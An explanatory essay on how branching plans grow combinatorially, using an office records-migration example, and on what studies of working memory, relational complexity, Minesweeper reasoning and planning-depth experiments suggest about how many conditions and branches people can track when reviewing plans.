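# How people follow branching plans, and what expertise changes

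## What is a branching plan, and why does it grow so fast?

A branching plan has a next step for each way events may turn out. Treatment protocols and evacuation plans have this form. Under a treatment protocol, for example, a doctor might stop a drug if the patient's fever falls and change the drug if it does not. Psychologists study how people make and use such plans, while researchers in decision analysis, economics and artificial intelligence study the plans themselves, using largely the same mathematics. Researchers in all these fields face the same difficulty: a plan for every eventuality soon has more branches than a person can hold in mind. This is a practical problem for a *reviewer*, a person who judges a plan that someone or something else has proposed, and AI systems now propose plans with a great many steps.

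### Plans, fixed sequences and trees

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011), a survey of the mathematics of planning under uncertainty, uses "plan", "policy" and "course of action" to mean a rule that fixes which action to take, given everything the planner has observed and done so far. The simplest kind is a fixed sequence, or "straight-line plan", such as doing A, then B, then C, whatever happens in between. If the planner knows the exact starting situation and can predict the effect of every action and every outside event, a fixed sequence is as good as any plan with branches, because the planner would learn nothing new along the way.

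Without that foresight, branches become useful. Kaelbling et al. (1998) draw a branching plan as a "policy tree". The top point is the first action. A line leads down from it for each thing the planner might then observe, and each line ends at the next action. The pattern repeats until the plan ends.

A plan can branch only where somebody finds something out, so a plan without any checks is a fixed sequence. *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (2026), a paper on robot planning, gives the example of a robot stacking two blocks, where the diagram of possible futures splits into different observations only after the robot looks. Boutilier and colleagues make a related distinction between an action that makes something true and an action that lets the planner find out *whether* it is true. Copying a file is an action of the first kind, and opening the copy to see if it is intact is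 one of the second.

A decision tree is a diagram of successive choices and outcomes, in which each point splits into the possibilities that follow it. Each of those continuations is a branch. The tree is bigger than any plan, since it includes the actions that the planner could take but will not. To get from the tree to one plan, as *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* explains, keep a single line at each point where the planner acts. The lines for different observations have to stay, because the planner does not get to choose among those. (Machine learning has "decision trees" too, but there, as Kaelbling et al. note, the words mean a compact rule for a decision with only one stage.)

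The size of a tree depends on its branching factor, the number of continuations at each point, and on its depth, the number of steps from the top to an end. The *horizon* is the number of stages over which the plan runs and its results count. Some tasks have no horizon that anyone can fix beforehand, since the work goes on until it reaches the goal. A long-horizon plan depends on many steps for its success, and its results appear late. These terms describe the task or the plan, whereas *planning depth* is the number of steps ahead a person considers. Nobody can observe planning depth directly. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues explain in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (2026) that researchers mostly infer what goes on in planning by fitting a computational model to people's choices and seeing how well it predicts them.

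Working memory is the small amount of information that a person can keep active and use at one time. *Working Memory Constrains Long-Term Memory in Children and Adults* contrasts it with long-term memory, which seems able to store effectively unlimited amounts for minutes, days or decades. A chunk is a group of elements that a person has learned to store and recall as one unit. Gobet, Lloyd-Kelly and Lane (2016) warn in *What's in a Name?* that the word covers both deliberate recoding, such as turning a string of binary digits into the number 1939, and the unconscious grouping that comes with long practice in a field like chess.

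### The growth rule

Suppose a person must make N decisions in a row, with K options at each. Each option at the first decision leads to a second decision with K options of its own, so two decisions make K × K possible sequences. Every further decision multiplies the total by K again, so N decisions make K^N sequences. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, this is why evaluating every possible sequence is infeasible.

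With three options at each decision, a plan with four decisions has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible sequences. Ten decisions give 59,049, and twenty give about 3.5 billion. Adding decisions increases the total faster than adding options. Doubling the options in the four-decision plan gives 6^4 = 1,296 sequences, while doubling the decisions gives 3^8 = 6,561.

This rule counts only the planner's choices. If each action can turn out in M ways, each step has K × M continuations, and the tree has (K × M)^N ends.

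### An office moves its records

Suppose an office moves its records to a new computer system in four stages. The staff export the records, convert them to a new format, load them into the new system, and then switch the daily work over. At the start of each stage, the office manager picks one of three actions: do the stage all at once, do it department by department, or hand it to a contractor. The stage then either succeeds or fails, and if it fails, some records are missing or garbled. The manager learns the result and goes on to the next stage either way. In a real move, the manager could also wait, go back, or find out only months later that a stage had failed, but this simpler version is enough to show how the plan grows.

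In a complete plan, the manager has chosen an action for every situation the plan can lead to. Stage one has a single decision point. Stage two has two, one for after a success and one for after a failure. Stage three has four, because the history may be success–success, success–failure, failure–success or failure–failure, and stage four has eight. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 decision points. Each of the eight actions at stage four can also succeed or fail, but no decision follows, so the plan has 8 × 2 = 16 ends. Each end completes one *outcome path*, the route from the first step to an end for one series of outcomes.

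The full tree also includes the actions that the manager did not pick. Each stage now has 3 × 2 = 6 continuations, each an action together with its outcome, so the number of ends grows from 6 to 36, 216 and then 1,296 (6^4) over four stages.

The manager could have written any of 14,348,907 different plans. A plan has 15 decision points, and the manager can choose any of the three actions at each one, regardless of the choices at the others, so the total is 3^15.

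| Stages in the move | Decision points in one plan | Outcome paths in one plan | Ends of the full tree | Possible plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 36 | 27 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 216 | 2,187 |
| 4 | 15 | 16 | 1,296 | 14,348,907 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 | 7,776 | about 618 trillion |

The last column grows much faster than the others. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (Aras, Dutech and Charpillet, 2007) gives the general formulas. With M outcomes per stage and N stages, one plan has (M^N − 1)/(M − 1) decision points, which here is (16 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 15. With K options at each decision point, the number of possible plans is K raised to that power. The paper calls this growth "doubly exponential" because the exponent itself grows exponentially with N.

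Nearly all of the fourteen million plans depend on feedback. If the manager never learned how a stage went, only the 81 fixed sequences would be possible. The fourteen million include those 81, in which the manager does the same thing at a given stage regardless of what has happened.

### Which count measures the difficulty?

Finding a good plan takes less work than examining all fourteen million separately, because most of them are nearly copies of one another. For example, two plans that differ only in what to do after three failures agree on 14 of their 15 decision points, so a planner needs to work out the shared part only once.

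Aras and colleagues exploit this overlap by listing the sequences of actions and outcomes from which plans are built, rather than whole plans. For the office, the list has 777 sequences: 3 that stop at the first action, 18 at the second, 108 at the third and 648 at the fourth. Any plan combines 15 of them. Their own problems were harder than the office's because several agents had to act without telling one another what they saw. On one standard four-step puzzle, their method took 72 seconds, while the earlier algorithm took a few hours.

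A manager could use the same overlap with pencil and paper by working backwards. At stage four the full tree has 216 decision points, one for each history of actions and outcomes. The manager picks the best of the three actions at each of them, then does the same for the 36 points at stage three, the 6 at stage two and the single point at the start. That makes 259 three-way choices, far fewer than fourteen million, though the work is tedious and hardly anyone would do it in their head.

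The tree may shrink further if different histories leave the planner in the same position. Boutilier and colleagues give three conditions for safely treating such histories as one: the planner can see the present situation in full, that situation contains everything from the past that affects the future, and the total value is a simple combination, usually a sum, of the value of each stage. Suppose the office only needs to know, at each stage, how many earlier stages failed. One plan then has 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 decision points rather than 15, and the number of possible plans drops to 3^10 = 59,049. This assumption could easily be false, since a fault in the export may need a different fix from a fault in the loading. The counts in the table are therefore upper limits. Someone who has run many such moves may also get below them by treating several familiar steps as one.

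### Making, following and judging

Making a complicated plan, following one and judging whether it is good place quite different demands on people, but discussions of how well people "handle" such plans often don't distinguish between the three.

Clinicians already distinguish making a plan from following one. In the Zoo Map Test, from a set of tests for problems with planning and self-control, the subject must visit six of twelve places on a map of a zoo while obeying certain rules, such as using some paths only once. According to *Cognitive Deficits Underlying Error Behavior on a Naturalistic Task*, the subject has to work out a route in the first part but is given one to follow in the second, which requires only basic sequencing. *A pilot study on the effect of cognitive training*, which used the test with Parkinson's patients, treats the comparison between the two parts as the measure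 of planning. The route in the second part is a fixed sequence, so the test does not show how well people follow a plan that branches, and neither part assesses whether a route is a good one.

Of these tasks, following the plan takes the office the least work. The manager goes down only one path of outcomes, so she carries out four of the fifteen instructions. But she must keep track of her place in the plan. At stage four, she needs to know how all three earlier stages went to tell which of the eight instructions applies. Aras and colleagues point out that any use of such a tree depends on this requirement, which game theorists call perfect recall.

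The planner has to fill in all fifteen points, and doing this well requires comparing them with the alternatives, which means considering the 259 choices again.

Judging has a definite form in the mathematics. Boutilier and colleagues define the expected value of a plan as a sum over everything that might happen:

EV(plan) = Σ V(h) × Pr(h | plan)

Here h is one complete course of events, V(h) is how good that course would be, and Pr(h | plan) is how likely it is if the planner follows the plan. In the office example, the sum has sixteen terms, one for each outcome path. A reviewer therefore needs a probability and a value for each path, which the diagram doesn't show.

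An example with invented numbers shows why the less likely paths matter. Suppose each stage has a 90 per cent chance of success, whatever happened before. The probability that all four stages succeed is then 0.9^4, or about 66 per cent. A proposal is most likely to describe this path at length, but a reviewer who reads only that path misses outcomes with a combined probability of about a third. Adding the four paths with exactly one failure brings the total to about 95 per cent. The other eleven paths, each with two or more failures, share the remaining 5 per cent. They still matter because the sum depends on value as well as probability, and these are presumably the paths on which the office loses its records for good.

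How much work it takes to judge a plan also depends on what "good" means. Boutilier and colleagues distinguish searching for the plan with the highest value from searching for an acceptable one, such as one that reaches the goal with a probability above some threshold. A reviewer can tell whether the office's plan is acceptable from its sixteen paths alone. To confirm that it is the best plan, the reviewer also has to know something about the plans nobody proposed, so judging the plan then takes most of the work of making one.

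### In the head and on paper

Each of these tasks also depends on whether the plan is written down or held in memory. Fifteen instructions fit easily on a sheet of paper, but remembering all fifteen, with the conditions attached to each, is hard even before the person starts to think about them.

*Behavioural assessment of the dysexecutive syndrome (BADS) in healthy elders* describes a task with 21 playing cards. The subject first says "yes" to red cards and "no" to black ones, and later says "yes" only if two cards in a row have the same colour. The tester leaves the current rule in view on a typed card to reduce the load on memory, but the subject still has to compare each playing card with the one before it. Written plans also help only partly. *Keeping the Spirits Up*, a study of children's working memory, gives following multi-step instructions as an example of using working memory,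 because a person has to remember and update information while doing the task. Even with the instructions on paper, the manager has to keep track of how the earlier stages went, unless she writes that down too.

People also mix the two. *Chunking in working memory via content-free labels* describes a meeting about two commercial plans, in which everyone says "Plan A" and "Plan B" and looks up the details in the documents when necessary. Keeping the details on paper makes the labels easy to remember and the plans easier to discuss, but people risk judging the plans badly if nobody looks the details up. Paper also has limits, because a reviewer would still have to read the office's full tree, whose 1,296 ends would fill 33 pages at forty lines to the page.

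## How many conditions can a person keep in mind at once?

Psychologists have put the limit on what a person can keep in mind at seven chunks, four chunks, four variables, three moving parts or about 14 bits. These figures measure different things, and none of them is a number of branches. Applying one to a plan like the office's depends on knowing what the researchers counted and what they asked people to do.

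### Seven items or four

The best-known estimate comes from George Miller's paper *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). People who hear a list once can immediately repeat about seven items. This number changes little when each item carries more information, as a word does compared with a digit, so Miller measured the limit in chunks rather than in amount of information. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that seven is too high because people in such tests silently repeat or group the items. He put the limit at three to five chunks when an experiment prevents both. Psychologists still disagree about whether the limit is a number of chunks. Some think people have a fixed mental resource that they spread more thinly as the items increase, so they remember each one less precisely.

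A chunk has no fixed size, so neither number can be converted into a number of branches without knowing what a particular person has learned to treat as a unit. A digit can be a chunk, and so can a procedure that someone has carried out a hundred times, including all its checks. People taking these tests also only have to remember items and repeat them, whereas someone judging a plan has to work out how its conditions affect one another.

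### Variables that act together

Graeme Halford, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, focused on that second demand. His measure, relational complexity, is the number of things a person must relate to one another in a single decision. "Larger than" relates two things, a subtraction such as 5 − 2 = 3 relates three, and a proportion such as 4/8 = 12/24 relates four.

People can often avoid a complex relation by splitting the task into steps. But as Halford and his co-authors explain in *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes*, a reply to their critics, splitting fails when pieces of information change one another's meaning. Take the statements "John is smarter than Stan" and "Tom is smarter than John". Given only the first statement, John could rank first or second of the three, and given only the second, he could rank second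 or third. A person has to consider both together to tell that he is second.

On this account, the load depends on the most complex step in a task and hardly at all on the task's length. Putting eight objects in order never requires relating more than three things at once, because the person only has to place each new object among those already in line. A long plan could likewise be easy if each step involves relating only a few things.

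Finding the steps can be harder than carrying them out, though. Halford and his co-authors give this puzzle: five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, so what day is tomorrow? If Sunday is day 1 and tomorrow is x, the puzzle becomes x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6, which most adults solve easily (x is 4, a Wednesday). The two problems have the same structure, but people have already learned in school how to break the equation into steps, whereas they have to grasp the structure of the word problem as a whole before they can break it up.

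Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested how many variables people could relate when they could not split the problem into parts. Participants saw bar graphs of made-up results about everyday topics, each with an incomplete description, and had to choose the wording that matched the graph. The 30 participants were academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in interpreting this kind of data.

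Every variable had two values. Suppose the graph shows that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones. If that preference is stronger for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes, there is a two-way interaction between freshness and flavor. In a three-way interaction, the size of that difference depends on a third variable, such as whether the cakes have icing. A four-way interaction adds a fourth variable in the same way.

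The design made chunking difficult in two ways. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news report on the study, gives the example of a baker who treats creaming butter, sugar and egg as a single step because she has done it so often. The participants had no such practice with the study's results, because the researchers had invented them. The variables also interacted, so participants could not deal with them one at a time.

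The researchers also kept the amount of material as equal as they could. For example, they compared one four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems. A four-way graph has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 bars and each three-way graph has 8, so participants saw 16 bars in either case.

Accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on the five-way problem participants did no better than chance. Their confidence also fell as the problems became more complex. "I kept losing information," one said after the harder problems. The University of Queensland's press release for the study, *How much information is too much information?* (2005), includes another remark, about the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

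Halford and colleagues concluded that four variables are at the limit of what people can process. That seems fair for problems like these, but they tested only one kind of problem on a small group. The participants knew how to read such graphs, so people without that training would presumably do worse. In the press release, Halford goes much further and claims that people could not understand a world with five dimensions. The experiment can't show that, since mathematicians routinely work with five dimensions by doing the algebra one step at a time, and the graphs kept participants from splitting the problem up in this way.

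### Why four variables are not four branches

Four variables with two values each have 16 combinations, so a participant who solved a four-way problem was dealing with 16 cases, one for each bar of the graph. She did not have to remember them because the graph stayed in front of her. A plan with four branches, however, may depend on only one variable, such as which of four departments finishes last.

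The number of branches also doesn't show whether the conditions interact. Suppose that at stage four of the office's move, after three earlier results, the manager's rule is to call in the contractor if two or more stages have failed. She can count the failures one result at a time, so she never has to consider them together. Now suppose instead that a failed export matters only if the conversion succeeded, and that a successful load reverses this. The tree is the same size, but she has to consider all three results together. If the move had six stages and all the earlier results interacted in this way, the last decision would depend on five results together, the number at which Halford's participants were guessing.

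People may not notice when they have too many conditions to keep in mind. In the University of Queensland release, Halford warns that a worker with too many variables to consider may give up or, more seriously, fall back on a simpler version of the task and make the wrong decision. He expects this mostly under time pressure or when circumstances combine in an unusual way. A reviewer who simplified a plan in this way would judge a simpler plan than the one proposed.

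### Three moving parts and six steps

Gary Klein studies how experienced people, such as firefighters and nurses, make decisions at work. *Sources of Power* (1998) describes cases that he and his colleague Beth Crandall reviewed, in which someone imagined a series of events to explain the past or foresee the future. Klein calls this mental simulation. In his account, experts who recognize a situation also use it to check the first option that comes to mind. The simulations in the cases rarely relied on more than three factors and usually ran through about six transitions from one state to the next. Klein compares building such a simulation to designing a machine with only three moving parts.

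One of his examples is the economist Andrzej Bloch, whom he asked to imagine how the Polish economy would fare in 1990 as it moved to a free market. Without prompting, Bloch reduced the question to inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. He expected inflation to reach an annual rate of about 1,000 per cent and then fall within months as people stopped buying, and it did. He also expected unemployment to rise faster than it did, and the exchange rate to reach 1,400 zlotys to the dollar, when it stayed at around 900. Bloch thought he was wrong on both because the government had softened the reforms.

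Bloch then imagined ways the reforms could fail and put their chance of success at 60 per cent. He handled the branches by running separate simulations, each with only a few parts. Klein's figures seem to describe a single simulation of this kind, and so to apply to one outcome path. They don't show how many such paths a person can compare.

Little evidence supports "three and six" as an exact limit. In *Gary Klein's Sources of Power*, a review of the book, Collins points out that Klein ran no experiments and relied on interviews and observations of people at work, which his team coded for patterns. In the study of firefighters, the interviewers asked about unusual incidents, which Klein admits amounted to asking for "their best stories". People leave things out when they tell a story, and whoever codes it has to decide where one step ends and the next begins, so the number six may partly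 reflect the storytelling and the coding. Klein is also inconsistent about the unit. He writes of six transitions in one place and six "transition states" in another, but six states in a row have only five transitions between them. Collins also finds it hard to take one successful economic forecast seriously when so many others have gone wrong.

Klein says the simulations are small because working memory is limited, and that people can get around the limit by treating a sequence of steps as one unit, or by writing things down or drawing a diagram. An expert's six steps could therefore cover dozens of separate actions. He also observes that people have trouble building a simulation when it has too many parts and the parts interact. This observation agrees with Halford's result and is probably safer to rely on than either of the book's numbers.

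### Keeping track of mines

In *Decompose, Deduce, and Dispose* (2025), Cheyette, Chen and colleagues measured capacity in a task much closer to keeping branches open. They used the computer game Minesweeper, in which the player works out which covered squares on a grid hide mines. Each open square shows how many of its neighbours hide mines. A covered square is a variable with two values, mine or no mine, and each number is a condition that several squares must meet together.

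In their first experiment, 114 people played 12 boards of 49 squares, with 10 mines and between 12 and 19 squares still to solve on each. The researchers excluded 11 of the players for poor or very hasty answers. The game highlighted one square at a time, the player said whether it held a mine, and the game then revealed the answer. The answers stayed visible for half the players, while the others had to remember them. Everyone solved half the boards in an order that kept the demands on memory low and half in an unhelpful order.

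Players whose earlier answers stayed on the board and players whose answers disappeared began about equally well, when there were few answers to remember. As the game went on, the players who could no longer see their earlier answers became less accurate, while the others stayed as accurate or improved. At the start of a board, the odds of a correct answer were about half as high in the unhelpful order, but this gap narrowed later if the answers stayed on the board.

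This is relevant to the office manager, who also has to keep track of earlier results. The players without visible answers had received the same information as the others, but they did worse because they had to remember it while they reasoned about the next square. If the same holds for plans, a written record of results so far would help most in the later stages.

Klein describes a more obvious failure of the same kind. His colleague Marvin Thordsen was observing a team managing the response to a forest fire in Idaho when they came to a question they had settled days before. Nobody could remember the decision. Thordsen, who was only supposed to watch, read it out from his notebook, and the team came to rely on him as its official memory. Forgetting over days is different from losing track in the middle of a thought, but a written record helped with both.

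### How the memory measure works

Cheyette and colleagues built a computer model of a player who can hold only a limited amount in mind at once. The model takes one number on the board and lists every arrangement of mines around it that would fit. It then adds a neighbouring number, extends the list to the new squares, and removes the arrangements that no longer fit. It either continues this way or discards the list and starts elsewhere, based on estimates of how much it will learn, how much it will forget and how long the step will take.

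The cost of keeping such a list in memory is

cost in bits = log₂ C(2^V, A)

Here V is the number of squares under consideration, so there are 2^V conceivable arrangements of mines. A is the number of arrangements that are still possible, and C(2^V, A) is the number of ways to choose A things out of 2^V. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. The formula therefore gives the number of yes-or-no answers it would take to pick out this particular list from all the lists of the same length. (Dividing 2^V by A instead would not work as a cost, because the result would fall as more possibilities survived, and forgetting some of them would then save no memory.)

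For example, imagine a row of covered squares, a to e, above a row of open ones. The number below b is 1, so there is one mine among a, b and c. That leaves three possible arrangements out of eight. There are 56 ways to choose three things out of eight, so specifying these three takes log₂ 56, or 5.8 bits. The number below c is also 1, so there is one mine among b, c and d. Three arrangements are still possible (b alone, c alone, or a and d together), but now out of 16. There are 560 ways to choose three out of 16, so specifying them takes 9.1 bits. If the number below d is 1 as well, there is one mine among c, d and e, and three arrangements remain out of 32. There are 4,960 ways to choose those, which makes 12.3 bits. If four arrangements remained out of 32, there would be 35,960 ways, or 15.1 bits.

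The added difficulty more than doubled over these three steps. The number of possibilities stayed at three, but the number of squares needed to specify each one grew.

When a list of possible mine arrangements exceeds the model's capacity, the model drops arrangements at random, each with the lowest probability that brings the list back within the limit. If it drops the only arrangement with a mine in a certain square, it mistakenly classifies that square as safe, even though each step of its reasoning is sound. With a capacity of 13.8 bits and four possible arrangements over five squares, each arrangement has about a 12 per cent chance of being dropped, so the chance of losing at least one is roughly 40 per cent.

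The 13.8 bits come from the second experiment. In it, 55 people played the same boards in any order they liked, but they could see only the squares inside a three-by-three window, which they moved with the mouse. They marked 92 per cent of the squares on a board correctly on average, and took 141 seconds per board. Cheyette and colleagues then looked for the model settings that best matched when the players marked squares correctly, and the best-fitting capacity was 13.8 bits.

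A version of the model with unlimited memory was much worse at predicting data that the researchers had held back for testing. A version in which players did not account for their own forgetting also did worse, by a third as much. This is good evidence that memory limits shaped how people played. The exact figure is less reliable, partly because it depends on the assumption that people store bare lists of arrangements, whereas a regular player may recognize a familiar row of numbers and remember it as one unit. The model was also better at predicting which squares people would get right (a correlation of 0.78) than which they would get wrong (0.49). Cheyette and colleagues also assume that people know exactly how much they have forgotten, though they admit this is unlikely.

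### From capacity to branches

Subject to that caution, the formula shows how quickly a capacity of 13.8 bits runs out. The table gives the largest number of possibilities that fit within it.

| Yes-or-no conditions | Combinations | Possibilities that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | any number |
| 5 | 32 | 3 |
| 6 | 64 | 2 |
| 7 | 128 | 2 |
| 8 to 13 | 256 to 8,192 | 1 |
| 14 | 16,384 | none |

(The table leaves out lists of nearly everything. Remembering that only three of the 32 combinations are impossible costs the same as remembering the only three that are possible.)

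With four conditions, a list of the surviving combinations needs at most 13.7 bits, when eight of the 16 survive. So the Minesweeper figure happens to be enough for any set of possibilities over four conditions but not for every set over five, and the performance of Halford's participants also broke down at five. This doesn't confirm the limit, because a capacity only slightly lower, say 13.6 bits, would remove the match, and the two tasks have little in common. Halford's participants could see all the data and had to grasp how it fitted together, while the Minesweeper players had to remember which possibilities they had not yet ruled out.

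For the office's four stages, the table suggests that the manager could just about keep track of which of the 16 outcome paths were still open. She would also have to remember what to do on each one. Specifying one of the 81 fixed sequences takes log₂ 81, or 6.3 bits. One of the 2,187 plans for three stages takes 11.1 bits, and one of the 14,348,907 plans for four stages takes 23.8. If a person's capacity for plans were also 13.8 bits, which Cheyette and colleagues did not test, she could remember any three-stage plan but not an arbitrary four-stage one.

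Few real plans are arbitrary, however. The rule "Work department by department, and bring in the contractor after any failure" covers all 15 decision points. A person who remembers the rule can work out any instruction when she needs it, so the capacity limits constrain her much less than the size of the tree suggests. They apply in full only when the plan has no such pattern or she has not found it.

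Halford's experiment supports a rough limit on how many unfamiliar conditions people can handle when the conditions all affect one another. People manage three, struggle with four and fail at five. If each condition has two values, that makes 8, 16 and 32 combinations. None of these studies supports a maximum number of branches. A plan with hundreds of outcome paths may still be manageable if each decision depends on one or two earlier results and somebody has written those results down.

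## How far ahead do people look, and along how many branches?

People who cannot hold a whole decision tree in mind can still examine part of it before choosing. In a fast touchscreen game with two options at each step, people scored about as well as a computer planner that looked four or five steps ahead. How many branches they considered is much less certain, because researchers mostly have to infer it from the choices people make.

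### Inferring depth from choices

To estimate a person's planning depth, researchers use a task in which they know the value of every step. They run computer planners that look different numbers of steps ahead on the same task, then find the planner whose choices or scores are closest to the person's.

Snider, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources*, illustrate looking ahead with two imaginary players, Arthur and Merlin, who climb a grid of disks worth different numbers of points. At each step a player moves to one of the two disks above. Arthur looks one step ahead, so he takes a disk worth 64 points over one worth 16. The best disk he can reach after that is worth 16, and he finishes with 80. Merlin looks two steps ahead and sees a disk worth 81 that he can reach only by taking the 16 first, so he does and finishes with 97. Someone who gives up 48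 points at the first step, as Merlin does, has probably looked at least two steps ahead.

In the real experiment, the grid scrolled down a touchscreen at one of two speeds, and larger disks earned more points. The researchers arranged the disks so that players who planned to different depths would take different routes. Moderate rewards drew players towards the edges. The largest rewards were in the last row, and only a player who looked well ahead could get into position for them.

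The computer planners varied in how many steps ahead they looked and how many steps they took before replanning. At the slower speed, people's scores matched those of a planner that looked four steps ahead and replanned at every step, and also those of one that looked five steps ahead but replanned only every three or four steps. At the faster speed, the matching planners looked less far ahead. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, likewise found that people planned less far ahead under time pressure in a three-step task.

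Snider and colleagues conclude that people trade depth against frequent replanning. The total scores don't quite show this, because two planners fit them equally well and people may have planned like only one of them. The researchers also compared individual moves and reaction times, and report that the results agree.

The method recovered the average planning depth of a simulated player, whose depth varied at random, to within about a tenth of a step. So it works on players who plan the way it assumes, but it would also assign a depth to someone who planned quite differently and happened to earn the same score.

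A person may also have some idea of what lies beyond the last step she works out. In the "plan-until-habit" models that Kuperwajs and colleagues describe, the planner looks ahead for some number of steps and then uses a learned estimate of how good the resulting situation is. Someone who looks two steps ahead and has a good estimate could easily make the same choices as someone who looks five steps ahead without one.

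### Stopping at a large loss

Snider's players chose as if they had compared every route up to their depth limit, or 16 routes at a depth of four. They didn't seem to save effort by chasing only the largest disks or avoiding the small ones. Other experiments, however, suggest that people leave out whole branches, and the best-known evidence is for branches that contain a large loss.

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) had 46 volunteers move between six boxes on a screen. Two buttons led from each box to two others, and each move won or lost a fixed sum. Most moves won or lost 20 pence, but one won 140 and a few lost a large amount. The volunteers first practised until, in nine tries out of ten, they could reach a given box in a set number of moves, up to four. They then had to earn as much as possible in a sequence of two to eight moves. On half the trials they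 had to enter the last two to four moves together, so they could not see the result of one move before choosing the next.

The researchers fitted a series of models to the choices. In the simplest, a person works out every sequence to the end. The next one adds a chance of stopping at each step and treating everything after it as worth nothing. In slightly simplified form:

value of a move = its own reward + (1 − p) × value of the best continuation

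Here p is the chance that a person stops looking ahead after a move. Suppose a move loses 70 and the next move wins 140. The first move then seems to be worth 70 if p is 0, −70 + 0.8 × 140 = 42 if p is 0.2, and 0 if p is 0.5. (These values of p are illustrative.) The pruning model has two such chances, one for stopping after a large loss and one for stopping after any other move.

The model that worked out every sequence correctly predicted 77 per cent of people's moves. The best model, which included pruning, predicted 91 per cent. For 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated chance of stopping the search along a sequence was higher after a large loss than after other moves.

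A person might also avoid such a branch because she looks all the way to the end but gives losses extra weight, as people often do with money. If the loss of 70 felt like 140, the pair of moves would again seem worth nothing. Huys and colleagues therefore fitted models that allowed for this, and estimated that a loss weighed about 1.4 times as much as an equal gain. The pruning models still explained the choices better, and extra weight on losses added nothing useful to the best model.

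Whether the volunteers accepted a large loss seemed to depend on the length of the problem as well as the size of the loss. When the large loss was 70 pence, they would accept it at the start of a three-move problem to reach the win that followed. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the win.

### A reflex, or a sensible way to save effort?

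Huys and colleagues argue that this pruning is a reflex. They divided the volunteers into three groups, with a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 pence. Pruning cost the 140 group nothing, because they could always avoid the large loss with a sequence that was at least as good as any other. It cost the other two groups money, the 70 group most of all. Someone who pruned only when it cost nothing should have pruned less in those two groups, but the estimated chance of stopping was about the same in all three.

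That is reasonable evidence, though each group had only 15 or 16 people, so the study could have missed a modest difference between them. The argument also depends on the model. In the raw choices, the 140 group avoided the loss more than the others did, which the researchers attribute to the larger loss rather than to more pruning.

Some apparent pruning could come from a sensible rule about where to look next. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* describes a model in which the planner explores the parts of the tree where more thought is most likely to help, and uses learned estimates for the rest. A branch that begins with a large loss is less likely to turn out best, so the planner has less reason to follow it. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, a plan-until-habit model reproduces how reward size affected the direction of planning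 in the task with six boxes. Such a rule can explain why people look elsewhere first, but it less easily explains why they kept doing so when it cost them money, unless the effort they saved outweighed the lost winnings.

Learned estimates can also mislead people. In the same experiment, moving into one box cost 20 pence but usually led to the win of 140 pence on the next move. With two or more moves left, people correctly went there 90 per cent of the time. With only one move left, they could no longer collect the win and should have made a different move, worth 20 pence, but they still went to the usual box about 40 per cent of the time. They seem to have relied on the move's good record without checking whether they could still collect the win.

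### Watching people search

People's choices give only limited evidence of how they planned. In one route-planning game, a player picks one of eight routes through a network of 16 values, but could look at those values in more than 2.7 billion different orders, many of which lead to the same choice.

In this game, players therefore had to click to see each value. They moved a cartoon spider three steps through a web, and each spot on the way was worth −10, −5, 5 or 10. Each click meant a three-second wait. Players could only look at spots next to the start or next to one they had already uncovered, and they could stop looking and move whenever they liked.

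The researchers compared the clicks of 95 players with those of an ideal planner, which maximizes its winnings minus a deduction for each value it uncovers. It therefore uncovers another value only if it expects this to improve its final choice by more than the deduction. The players came fairly close to this ideal. They earned about 0.9 points less per round than the most they could have expected from the same number of clicks, and about 4.9 points more than they would have by clicking at random. About 82 per cent of their clicks continued a route that was the best so far, or tied for best, compared with 52 per cent for random clicking. They were also more likely to stop looking once one route was well ahead of the next best.

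After a bad value, players usually turned to another route, as the ideal planner did. This would look like pruning to anyone who saw only the final choices. The experiment therefore makes it less likely that all pruning is a reflex, though its losses were smaller than those in the task with the boxes.

The players also changed their search to suit the problem. In a second experiment, 298 people chose among four five-step routes that shared only their starting point. People tended to look at the beginning of several routes when the extreme values were all in the first step, but followed one route to its end before trying another when those values were all in the last step. In a third experiment, 291 people could click anywhere, and those who knew that the largest values came last often looked there first and worked backwards. When the values were equally variable everywhere, people mostly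 searched forwards from the start, even though this order gave the ideal planner no advantage.

People are probably not this efficient in their heads. The uncovered values stayed on the screen, so players did not have to remember them, whereas the Minesweeper players in the last section became less accurate when they had to remember earlier answers. The waiting time also made it obvious how long each look would take, and people get no such reminder about their next thought when they are only thinking.

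### Planning in stages

People can also shorten the search by splitting a problem into parts. Huys, Lally and colleagues (2015) studied this in *Interplay of approximate planning strategies*, using a task with six positions like the boxes above. The accompanying commentary, *How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time* (Daniel, Schuck and Niv, 2015), describes problems of three to five moves, with three moves that lost 70 points and one that won 140. Nobody told the participants how to plan.

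Participants mostly split the problems into short sequences that ended with the large win. They also reused sequences they remembered, which saved them from working out the same moves again. Different people came to prefer different sequences, depending on their early experience with the task. If they had no useful sequence from where they were, they seemed to move one step and try to plan from the new position.

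The researchers calculated that the way people split the problems saved nearly as much work as possible. But splitting could also make people miss the best route, as in one five-move problem that Daniel and colleagues discuss. The best route won 140 points twice and lost 70 three times, for a total of 70. Most people took the second-best route, which was worth 60. Its first part, up to the first large win, earned more than the first part of the best route, and it didn't require them to think past a large loss at the very start.

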